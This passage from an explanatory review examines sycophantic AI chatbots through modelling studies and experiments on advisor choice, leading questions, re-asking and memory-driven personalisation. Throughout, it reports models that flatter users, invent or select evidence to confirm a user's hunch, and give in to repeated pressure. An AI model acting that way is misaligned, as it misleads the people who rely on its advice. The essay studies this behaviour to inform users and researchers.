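Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about users who reason just as well. In their model, a Bayesian user tells a chatbot her hunch about how something works. The chatbot replies with examples of what she would see if the hunch were correct, and she treats them as a fair sample of the world.

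She becomes surer of her hunch with each example, but Batista and Griffiths prove that people in her position get no closer to the truth on average. Suppose a hundred people can't decide between two explanations, one of them false. About fifty mention the true one and about fifty the false one, and each person gets examples that fit the explanation they mentioned. After a long conversation nearly everyone is certain, but only about half are right, the same as if they had guessed at the start. The examples were connected to the truth only through whatever had led people to their hunches.

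Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. They mostly proposed sets that fitted their first idea. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would try 8-10-12, learn that it fitted the rule, and feel encouraged, although the rule required only that the numbers increase.

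In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and the chatbot, GPT-5.1, supplied the examples. The 557 participants started with 2-4-6 and, in each of three rounds, stated their guess at the rule and how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Every example the researchers specified obeyed the true rule, but they varied whether the examples also fitted the participant's guess.

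| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The effect on confidence is clear. People who saw only examples that fitted their guess became surer of it, including those who were wrong, while people who saw random examples lost most of their confidence in it. The effect on finding the rule is less consistent. Random examples helped a great deal, but the difference between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance. Even with random examples, about seven in ten people learned that their guess was wrong but did not find the rule.

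Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot has the same effect as one told to confirm people's ideas. The results do match, but sycophancy may not be the reason. Most people who see 2-4-6 probably think of numbers going up by two, so a chatbot that gave everyone 8-10-12 would seem to confirm their guess without responding to it. Praise didn't appear to be the problem either. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate for the ordinary chatbot.

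The experiment also can't show whether people are able to discount flattery, because none of the groups learned that the chatbot might be choosing examples to suit them. It does show that an initial leaning alone can make people overconfident, since nobody has a reason to want a rule about even numbers to be true.

### Spirals of belief

In long conversations, what the user says next depends on what the chatbot said last. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a user who is undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current beliefs. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies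 sycophantically, it reports whatever evidence would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make that evidence up.

If a user voices a doubt about vaccines, a sycophantic reply increases the doubt, and the user is then more likely to voice it again. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot and a naive user. It happened significantly more often when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when all were. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but didn't prevent it, because the chatbot could still pick whichever fact supported the user's doubt.

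They then simulated an informed user, who knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often this one was sycophantic. She had to estimate that while also working out the truth about vaccines. She spiralled far less often at every level of sycophancy. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, her risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. It fell once about 60% were, because she could then quickly tell that the chatbot was agreeing with whatever she said. When the chatbot could report only true facts, she found the flattery harder to detect and spiralled more often than when it could make things up.

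Chandra and colleagues correctly conclude that even an ideal reasoner who has been warned is vulnerable, but probability theory puts a low limit on her risk. An undecided person can become 99% sure of a false answer only if she sees evidence that would be 99 times as likely if that answer were true. If she correctly understands how the evidence reaches her, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. A naive user lacks this protection, and her risk with a fully sycophantic chatbot is 50%. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots. Among a billion users, a risk of one in a thousand would affect a million people.

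### What users would have to know

The users in all these models update their beliefs rationally, but they differ in what they know. Batista and Griffiths assume that the user doesn't realise the chatbot's examples depend on what she has told it, as do Chandra and colleagues for their naive user. Conlon and Schwardmann assume that people know about the flattery and are right about how much to expect on average. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows that the chatbot may flatter her but has to work out how often. Whether people can discount flattery therefore depends on how well they can estimate it.

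Users may not reliably learn from experience how much to discount flattery, because the amount varies with the subject. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which models accepted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics, and were more sycophantic about opinions than about facts. Someone who has learned from checking sums that an assistant keeps to its correct answers would expect too little flattery when she asks whether to change jobs, and she is also less likely to find out if that advice was wrong.

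Even people who notice flattery don't always discount it. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral into delusion. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some participants became more sceptical when they noticed sycophancy, while others accepted or welcomed it. Someone who only wants an accurate answer has good reason to correct for flattery, but someone hoping for permission may prefer not to.

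## Do people choose advisors who agree with them?

People may ask someone who tends to agree with them because they hope for a yes or because they only want the right answer. Researchers can tell these motives apart when people can see which advisor is usually right, because only those who want agreement should then stay with a less accurate one. Gordon and Schweitzer found that people more often consult a likely supporter, but this doesn't show which motive they had, because nobody can look up whether quitting a job was the right answer.

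### Agreement against accuracy

Pescetelli and Yeung found that people come to trust advisors who often agree with them, and that these advisors influence them more, particularly if people never learn the correct answers. In their first experiment, participants had to listen to whichever advisor came next. Jaquiery and Yeung later let people choose their advisors, in nine online experiments with 360 participants after exclusions. They also used questions that have correct answers.

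Participants first answered a block of questions with one computerised advisor, then a block with another. In the final block, they answered each question, chose which of the two advisors to hear from, and could then revise their answer. In the dots task, they judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and they answered 60 questions with each advisor before the final block. In the dates task, they judged whether an event, such as the first four-minute mile, happened before or after a given year. They answered only 15 questions with each advisor, then chose between them on ten more. In some of the dates experiments, participants saw the correct answers during the first two blocks.

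The advisors differed in how often they were right, how often they agreed with the participant, or both. Jaquiery and Yeung made one advisor more agreeable but no less accurate by having it agree more often both when participants were right and when they were wrong. In the dots task, the agreeable advisor agreed with participants on 77% of questions and the other on 52%, but both were right 71% of the time.

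| Advisors on offer | Which choice the figures count | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More or less accurate | More accurate | 57% | 45% (could be chance) | 67% |
| More or less agreeable | More agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% (could be chance) |
| Agreeable or accurate | Agreeable | 46% (could be chance) | 51% (could be chance) | 17% |

People who never saw the correct answers picked the more agreeable advisor 63% of the time. Those who got feedback picked it 52% of the time, as we would expect if people used agreement only as a substitute for knowing who was right. But the difference could be due to chance, so these two experiments don't establish that feedback removes the preference. In the dates task, the agreeable advisor was also slightly less accurate than the other (67% against 71%), which gave people with feedback a small reason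 to avoid it.

The evidence is much stronger where participants had to choose between agreement and accuracy. In the dates version of this test, participants had to estimate a year. The accurate advisor's answers were about 4 years from the truth and 16 from the participant's own estimate, and the agreeable advisor's were the reverse. People who had seen the correct answers chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time, the largest preference in any of the nine experiments, although they earned no extra money for being right. They had good reason to choose it, because while participants were getting to know the advisors, the accurate one reduced their average error by 9.7 years and the agreeable one by only 1.5.

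Without feedback, participants chose the agreeable and the accurate advisor almost equally often. Neither view predicts this, because people should strongly prefer the agreeable advisor whether they judge advisors by counting agreements or simply like to hear that they are right. In the dots version, the agreeable advisor agreed with participants on 80% of questions and the accurate one on 63%. This 17-point gap is about twice the 8-point gap that was enough for people to favour the more accurate of two advisors in another dots experiment.

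Although choices split evenly overall, individuals differed widely. Some participants chose the accurate advisor every time, some chose the agreeable one every time, and the rest fell in between. Someone picking at random would almost never choose the same advisor thirty times in a row, so at least some of these preferences were real. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that opposite preferences may have cancelled out, or that people who couldn't tell the advisors apart settled on one for arbitrary reasons. Each person took part in only one experiment, so we can't tell from these results whether preferring agreement is a lasting trait.

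Jaquiery and Yeung think the agreeable advisor in the dots task may also have put some participants off by making them suspicious. An independent advisor should agree with people less often when they are nearly guessing than when they feel sure. This advisor agreed with 80% of participants' answers whether or not they were right, so it would have agreed with most of their guesses too.

None of these participants had a reason to want the four-minute mile to have first been run before or after a certain year. The experiments show that people who only lean towards an answer can favour an advisor who agrees with them when they have nothing better to go on, and that most abandon a much less accurate advisor once they see its record. People who want a particular answer might be more reluctant to do so. They also often ask questions on which feedback comes late or never.

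### When a like-minded source is a mistake

People may also consult like-minded sources because they misjudge which source will tell them more. Suppose the nurse is 80% sure that the new hospital is a good place to work. She can ask one of two former employees, an enthusiast or a critic. Her best choice depends on whether their bias leads them to say false things or to leave out true ones.

Suppose both advisors are sometimes wrong. The enthusiast always praises a good hospital, but also praises a bad one a fifth of the time. The critic always condemns a bad hospital, but also condemns a good one a fifth of the time. The nurse should ask the enthusiast. He never condemns a good hospital, so a warning from him would mean the hospital is bad. A warning from the critic would often be false, because the hospital is probably good.

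If the enthusiast and the critic never lie but sometimes keep quiet, the enthusiast speaks up 80% of the time when a hospital is good but only 60% of the time when it is bad. The critic's rates are reversed. When the nurse hears nothing, her best guess is still that the hospital is good, so she will be wrong only if it is bad and nobody tells her, which is less likely with the critic.

| How the former employees are biased | Nurse is right if she asks the enthusiast | Nurse is right if she asks the critic |
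|---|---|---|
| They sometimes say false things | 96% | 84% |
| They sometimes keep quiet | 92% | 96% |

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018), participants made a series of choices between two computerised sources. They knew the odds that a hidden state was "green" or "orange" and could see how each source was biased. They picked one source, received its signal, and earned money if they guessed the state correctly. Someone who reasoned well would pick the source biased toward the more likely state when the bias produced false signals, and the source biased against it when the bias withheld signals.

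Many people picked the like-minded source in both situations. They were about as common as people who chose correctly, and twice as common as people who always picked the opposing source. A smaller group chose whichever source was most likely to give a definite answer. Given these proportions, at most about 40% of participants can have been seeking confirmation. People who chose the better source improved on their starting guess about seven times as much as people who chose the worse one.

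A wish for a particular answer probably doesn't explain this. The experimenters set the starting odds and kept changing them, so nobody had time to become attached to green or orange. Participants also couldn't have thought that the like-minded source was better informed, because they knew exactly how often each source would mislead them. Charness and colleagues also assigned sources to some participants directly, and people of every type made better guesses with the better source, so they could use good information even though they didn't choose it.

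In survey answers, participants often explained and defended their rule, sometimes with thoughtful but mistaken arguments about probability. Those who did badly on reasoning tests were more likely to use a faulty rule. Charness and colleagues conclude that some confirmation-seeking is an error of reasoning. Consulting like-minded sources is therefore only weak evidence that someone wants to be told she is right.

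Their distinction also applies to chatbots. A chatbot that mentions a plan's advantages more reliably than its drawbacks is biased by omission, even if all its statements are true. The nurse, who already favours the move, would then learn more from a source that is quicker to mention drawbacks, such as a critical colleague.

### Choosing between AI advisors

People seem to prefer AI assistants that share their opinions. In Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 1,000 people talked to assistants that the researchers had given various personalities and opinions. Participants consistently preferred the assistants that agreed with them, and found them more trustworthy. They may therefore have preferred these assistants because they thought them better informed.

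An experiment with everyday dilemmas appears to show the opposite. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in Britain and the United States fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. Each dilemma came with replies from three chatbots, and participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision.

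The replies depended on each participant's values. For someone who ranked caring for others above achievement, one bot recommended going to the party because it would show that she cares. A second also recommended going, but because it would strengthen her reputation. The third appealed to her concern for her friend but recommended staying at home, because a friendship lasts better if she doesn't overextend herself.

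In 40% of choices, participants picked the bot that shared their values but recommended the option those values did not favour. They picked the bot that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured in 31%, and the bot that matched only the decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it rests on reasons they accept.

But participants never said which option they preferred. Park and colleagues inferred it from the questionnaire, and acknowledge that people's values may not match their decisions. Suppose the questionnaire identified people's real preference in 60% of cases, and that they always picked a bot that recommended what they wanted, whatever its reasons. The bot with the other recommendation would then get 40% of the choices, and the two bots with the inferred recommendation would get about 30% each. Park and colleagues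 found almost exactly these figures, so their result is as consistent with people wanting agreement as with people wanting an alternative. Asking participants for their own decision before showing them any replies would help to separate these explanations.

The preference also weakened when participants chose a bot for new tasks without seeing what it would recommend. Compared with the earlier choices, the balance between the two bots that shared their values shifted by 12.9 points towards the one that had also matched their decisions. For advice on personal matters, such as a conflict with someone close, 41% of those who picked a bot chose the one that had matched both their values and their decisions, while 30% and 29% chose the other two. These differences were not quite statistically significant. The choices were hypothetical, but they were more realistic than the earlier ones in one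 respect, because people usually have to choose an advisor before they know what it will recommend.

Participants declined every bot in 12% of choices about whom to consult and in 38% of choices about which bot should act on their behalf. Those whose values pointed more clearly one way were more likely to decline. When choosing whom to consult, the third of participants with the weakest priorities declined every bot 5% of the time, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. People who know what matters to them may sometimes skip advice instead of looking for someone who agrees with them.

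### Liking a chatbot and going back to it

Most experiments with agreeable chatbots measure how much people like the chatbot after a conversation. In one part of Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people each talked to one of four versions of the same model about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Naveed and Fain told one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable. The default version had no such instructions.

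Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default, and 3.73 for trust, compared with the default's 4.26. Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings.

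The default version may have left little room for improvement. On three tests with two possible answers, it matched the user's opinion on 72% to 80% of questions, while a model that ignored that opinion would match it about half the time. People may therefore like a moderate amount of agreement without wanting more. Or they may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement, since its instructions could have changed both. Participants didn't cut their conversations with that version short. They averaged 3.6 exchanges per topic, against 3.3 to 3.4 for the other versions, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that they were content to continue, because the study capped each discussion at seven exchanges.

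An experiment by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior* (2026) used problems closer to the nurse's. According to Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model on its default settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more, and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model's effects were close to those of the validating chatbot.

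Wanting to use a chatbot again is closer to choosing an advisor than enjoying a conversation is, but it is only an intention. Hall and Hart's participants reported this intention after a single conversation, and each had tried only one of the three chatbots. Their choice might also depend on what they needed. Lee points out that not every conversation is for learning and someone who has had a hard day may want comfort. The same person might choose the validating chatbot after a quarrel and the challenging one before signing a lease.

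Companies collect similar evidence about which replies their users like. Lee recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model noticeably more flattering. The company attributed this partly to training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable replies. But a user gives a thumbs-up after reading a reply, gives up nothing by doing so, and may never have considered asking anyone else.

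People can rate one source higher and still choose another. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes a study in which people rated empathetic messages from AI more highly than those from other people, and felt more heard and cared for. When they could choose which kind to receive, they still preferred the human ones. The study was about empathy, not advice, and people may value a human's sympathy because it takes effort. But the result shows that high ratings for an agreeable assistant aren't enough to conclude that people would choose it.

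### Asking again after an unwelcome answer

Advisor shopping means choosing, changing or re-asking advisors to get a preferred answer. It is harder with human advisors than with chatbots. If the nurse's colleague warns her against the move, she has to find someone else, explain the offer again and take up that person's time, and she risks offending her colleague. With a chatbot, she can ask again in a few seconds, start a new conversation, or try another company's model.

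The closest evidence on what people do after an unwelcome reply concerns politics. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three online studies of conversations with ChatGPT. The first examined the prompts of two groups of more than 500 people. Participants showed little sign of looking for information that supported their views on subjects such as immigration, and no sign of avoiding opposing information. In the second, 970 people received replies that supported their views, opposed them or were balanced. They found the opposing replies least credible, and after reading them became more likely to seek information on their own side. In the third, 495 people chose arguments to read from previews, and more of the arguments they chose agreed with them than disagreed.

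These results suggest that people may start looking for agreement only after the first answer disappoints them. They also resemble older findings about news. According to Jaquiery and Yeung, there is moderate evidence that people seek out like-minded sources but poor evidence that they avoid opposing ones, and the evidence for both looks weaker in more realistic studies.

Looking for supporting information after an opposing reply is not quite advisor shopping. People might do it because they want to be right, or because a surprising answer deserves a check. Studying advisor shopping directly would require counting how often people regenerate a reply, open a new chat or switch models. The experiments with AI advisors didn't count this. Naveed and Fain, like Hall and Hart, gave each participant a single chatbot, and Park and colleagues' participants read replies written in advance.

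Asking an assistant again until it says yes makes that yes weaker evidence that the plan is good. Suppose an assistant approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and each answer is independent of the last. A nurse keeps asking about her plan until the assistant approves it or she reaches her limit on the number of times she asks.

| Most times she will ask | Chance of a yes if the plan is good | Chance of a yes if the plan is bad | What "it said yes" should do to the odds that the plan is good |
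|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | Multiply by 4 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | Multiply by 2.7 |
| 5 | Over 99% | 67% | Multiply by 1.5 |
| 10 | Over 99% | 89% | Multiply by 1.1 |

The last column is for someone who knows only the nurse's limit and that she got a yes, such as a sister who hears that the chatbot approved. The nurse also saw the refusals. If the assistant said no twice before it said yes, she should divide the odds that her plan is good by 4. Asking again misleads her only if she forgets the refusals or finds excuses for them.

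In practice, a model's answers to the same question are not independent, because they come from the same training and share many of its errors. If the model approves a bad plan once, it will probably approve it again, and if it rejects a plan, she may need many attempts to get approval. Each extra answer therefore gives her less information than in the calculation. A second colleague's opinion takes more effort to get but is usually worth more, because the colleague has had different experiences and makes different mistakes. Another company's model probably falls somewhere in between.

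She could also stay in the same conversation and argue. In *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, Hedrih (2026) describes a test that repeated the same false statement to seven models. The most resistant model accepted the statement in 0.08% of its replies, and the most easily swayed in 12.3%. Naveed and Fain applied more pressure, using a simulated user who repeatedly challenged the model's answers and supported wrong ones. The default version of their model ended with the correct answer on 60% of questions, the accuracy-first version on 82% and the strongly agreeable one on 9%. Both tests covered questions of fact. Whether to move to another city is partly a matter of opinion, and models tend to be more sycophantic about opinions, so the nurse would probably need less persistence to get the model to agree.

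## How the way a question is asked shapes the answer

The nurse may not have to argue with the chatbot or ask it twice, because the wording of her first question can already make a yes likely. She could ask:

"I'm a nurse choosing between my current job and one in another city. The new job pays slightly less and includes night shifts. My sister lives there. I haven't checked what housing costs. What are the main reasons for and against moving?"

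Or she could ask:

"I've been offered a nursing job in my sister's city, and I'm pretty sure I should take it. The pay is only slightly lower and I've seen some lovely flats. It's worth it to be near family, isn't it?"

The second version is a leading question, a request for advice that reveals or argues for the asker's preferred answer. She says she is leaning toward moving, gives only reasons to move, and leaves out the night shifts and the cost of housing. She also reduces the decision to whether being near family is worth a small pay cut. If the chatbot's answer is hesitant, she can push back by saying how much happier she would be.

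Stating a leaning or pushing back changes the answer only if the advisor gives some weight to what the person asking thinks or wants. Leaving out the night shifts can mislead even an advisor who never flatters anyone. An honest assistant might advise caution if told about the night shifts and recommend the move if not.

### Why people put their own answer in the question

People who ask for a number often suggest one. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) calls the suggested number an anchor, because it gives advisors a starting point that makes it harder to form their own view. Anchors appeared in 20% to 50% of requests for quantitative advice, depending on the sample. *How To Avoid Anchors And Get Truly Independent Advice* (Gaskell) gives an example from Reddit's personal finance forum, where someone might ask whether four credit cards are too many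 instead of asking how many to have.

Reif and colleagues ran five studies with 6,981 people to find out why people include anchors. People included them more often when they wanted to seem capable and hard-working, and less often when they wanted to avoid influencing the advisor. Including anchors did make a better impression. According to Gaskell, people who had used anchors advised others later not to, so they seem to have known the drawback.

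People can ask leading questions without wanting agreement. An employee who asks her manager whether eight weeks is enough for a project may only want to show that she has thought about it, and may be happy to hear that it needs twelve.

She may also mention eight weeks because the number is on her mind. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif and colleagues tested this in two further studies with 2,109 people. Those who had thought more deeply about a decision before asking were more likely to anchor their advisor. The usual advice to think for yourself before asking can therefore backfire, because people who follow it have a conclusion ready to share. The extra reasons that Gordon and Schweitzer counted in people's requests could come from the same habit.

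Few people need to impress a chatbot, so the wish to impress should matter less when they ask one for advice. But someone who has been looking at flats for weeks will still have her conclusion in mind when she starts typing.

An anchor, such as the asker's own guess, makes advice less accurate, especially if it is extreme, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Seeking Advice from Others*. It also pushes different advisors' errors in the same direction. Gaskell reports an experiment in which people estimated a building's height with help from six advisors. Those who included their own guess when asking ended up with less accurate answers because the advisors' replies were too much alike.

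When a judge mentions her own estimate before asking for advice, she loses more of the benefit of averaging if she has more advisors. Under the same assumptions, averaging her estimate with one advisor's reduces her typical error by nearly 30%, and averaging it with six advisors' reduces it by 62%. If she mentions her estimate first and each advisor moves halfway towards it, the reductions are only 21% and 40%. The six advisors then seem to confirm her estimate, but their answers are closer to it because she told them what it was.

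### Human advisors who go along

Human advisors also adjust their advice to the opinion of the person asking when that opinion is wrong. In *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 346 people advised a fictional client on whether properties were worth more or less than the price shown, and how much to bet on it. They first gave advice without knowing the client's opinion, then advised on the same properties again after seeing it. When they saw an opinion, it contradicted their first advice half the time.

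Advisors moved towards the client's opinion even when their bonus depended on accurate advice. In that version of the study, which had 62 people, advisors were more likely to follow correct opinions than wrong ones. But when the client was wrong, the odds of an advisor switching were still about 2.3 times as high after the client disagreed with them as after the client agreed.

Luo and colleagues see this as conformity. But the advisors were students who knew little about property prices and could only partly tell which opinions were wrong, so they could reasonably treat another person's view as evidence.

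A third round provides better evidence that the advisers wanted to fit in with the client. Everyone advised on the same properties again, without seeing any opinions. Some believed they had the same client and others that they had a new one. If the client's opinions had simply persuaded them, their advice should not have depended on which client they thought they had. But the odds of keeping a changed judgement were about 40% lower among those who thought they had a new client.

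In two more experiments, clients accepted or rejected each piece of advice. When a client was more likely to accept advice that contradicted their own opinion, advisors agreed slightly less often. They still tended to agree, possibly because, according to the computer model that best fitted their choices, they learned a lot from having agreeable advice accepted and little from having it rejected. When clients rejected most advice, whether or not it agreed with them, the adjustment was too small to distinguish from chance. A person who welcomes frank advice may therefore have to show it many times before her friends stop agreeing with her.

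### Narrow searches

Wording affects search engine results in a similar way. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their views on six subjects and for the words they would type into Google to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the search terms favored one side, depending on the subject. For example, people who thought caffeine was healthy were more likely to search for its benefits.

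Beliefs were only weakly linked to how search terms leaned, explaining 2% to 6% of the differences, and about 12% when another group chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that second group said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed. People may not notice such a motive, but the pattern remained when Leung and Urminsky excluded those who reported it. An initial leaning could produce the same pattern in people with no preferred answer, because people search for what they already have in mind.

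Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people search terms to test whether the wording mattered. People who searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" came to view it more favourably than those who searched for "nuclear energy is bad", and the same happened with five other subjects. The wording also affected a real choice in an experiment with 346 students. Of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine, 52% chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

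ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect, even though they mentioned the opposing view. People who saw answers to opposite questions differed in their views by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's views differ to begin with.) With Google, the gap was about the same for gas prices, smaller for crime and much larger for nuclear energy. These results don't suggest that chatbots are generally worse than search engines in this respect.

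Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found that people searched more selectively when they used language models to learn about politics, and called the result a "generative echo chamber", according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). A later study, *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?*, found little selectivity in people's prompts to ChatGPT until they had received an opposing reply.

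People who look for confirmation don't always find it. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes an experiment that gave people different goals for an online search about misinformation. Searching reduced false beliefs whatever the goal. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to look for support for it, though they may have had the most to correct. A one-sided question can still help correct a false belief if the source answers with facts the asker didn't want.

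### When models give way

Whether a model comes to endorse the answer a user wants depends on what the user asks. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight models in neutral wording, then had a scripted user insist on a particular answer three times. They counted how often a model that initially did not endorse that answer endorsed it at the end.

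Models accepted a wrong answer to a simple factual question in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they accepted it in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it and in 48% when refuting it took 12 or 16. On questions with no answer to check, results differed greatly between models.

| What the user insisted on | Average of eight models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
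| An exact value for something nobody has measured | 8.0% | 0% (Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5) | 35.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% | 0.4% (Grok 4.3) | 51.4% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| A personal choice about wellbeing | 77.0% | 38.6% (Grok 4.3) | 99.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

The nurse's question belongs in the last row. Some of that 77% may be harmless, since a personal choice has no correct answer and a model might reasonably treat a user's insistence as a sign of what matters to her. But if most models endorse whatever choice a user insists on, she can learn little from their endorsement about whether the choice is good.

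Simply repeating the user's answer got the model to endorse it in 15% of conversations across all types of question, slightly more often than adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal. When models ended up endorsing the user's answer, they had already done so after the first push in 84% of cases.

Models usually gave in to users on hard puzzles because they didn't know the answer. They accepted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could rarely solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they could reliably solve. All eight models had extended reasoning switched off. When Yang and colleagues set it to the maximum for two of them, neither accepted any wrong answers to reasoning questions. On personal choices, it lowered Claude Sonnet 5's endorsements from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%. More reasoning helps a model check an answer, but it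 doesn't reliably reduce endorsements of personal choices, which have no correct answer to check.

Assistants may be more likely to side with users who argue their case than with users who state a position and keep asking for the assistant's opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in Brazilian Portuguese between simulated users and 13 assistants on 38 disputed subjects. The median rate at which assistants mirrored the user was 50% when users stated their position and kept asking for an opinion, and 79% when they argued their side and never asked. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because an assistant that was never asked for its opinion could count as agreeing if it only conceded the user's arguments. Still, someone who wants a second opinion should probably ask for one, rather than just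 make her case and see whether the assistant objects.

None of these conversations lets us compare a neutral first question with a leading one from the same person. Jain and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. In one, models agreed more often when users put their view in the original question than when they raised it in reply to an answer. In the other, models agreed more with beliefs users presented as their own than with beliefs they attributed to someone else.

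### What the assistant already knows

An assistant can slant its advice towards a user's view, as Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot did, only if it can tell what that view is. The user doesn't have to state it in the question. Suppose the nurse asks the neutral version after a week of asking the same chatbot about flats near the new hospital and how to word a resignation letter. If the chatbot keeps a record of past conversations, it has plenty of evidence of what she wants.

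People use such clues too. In Luo and colleagues' first experiment, advisors could not see the client's opinion of some properties. They still recommended smaller bets on those properties to clients who usually bet cautiously, and larger bets to clients who usually bet boldly.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of past conversations on five models released in 2025. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, each sending it 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave the models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended by asking whether the writer had been wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the writer had done anything wrong.

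Each model answered with no background, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile summarizing what those conversations revealed about the student.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
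| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The large increases with memory profiles may not come from the memories themselves. Each profile came with an instruction to personalise replies, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. Unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about any user also made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9. So this part of the study shows that background can make a model more lenient, but not that the model inferred what a student wanted to hear.

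To test that more directly, a second part of the study had two of the models explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's past conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views. On average, the conversations made no clear difference. But when a model could accurately guess a student's politics from them, its explanations moved closer to the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Many of the conversations had been about coursework, cooking or travel, so a neutral question may get a slanted answer because of something the user typed days earlier for another purpose.

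### Which changes in wording help

The best-supported remedy is to leave one's own answer out of the question. In Reif and colleagues' research, this kept the advisors' errors separate from the asker's. People who worry about looking unprepared can say they have an answer but want to hear the advisor's first. According to Roberto (2025), in *How to Ask for Advice (and Why Many Ask Incorrectly)*, one of the studies tested such a message and found that it may make as good an impression as giving the number. With a chatbot, the nurse can just leave her answer out.

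She can leave out her conclusion and still say what she cares about. An advisor who doesn't know that she wants to live near her sister can't give her good advice about moving. The neutral version mentions this wish as one of the facts, without adding that she has almost decided.

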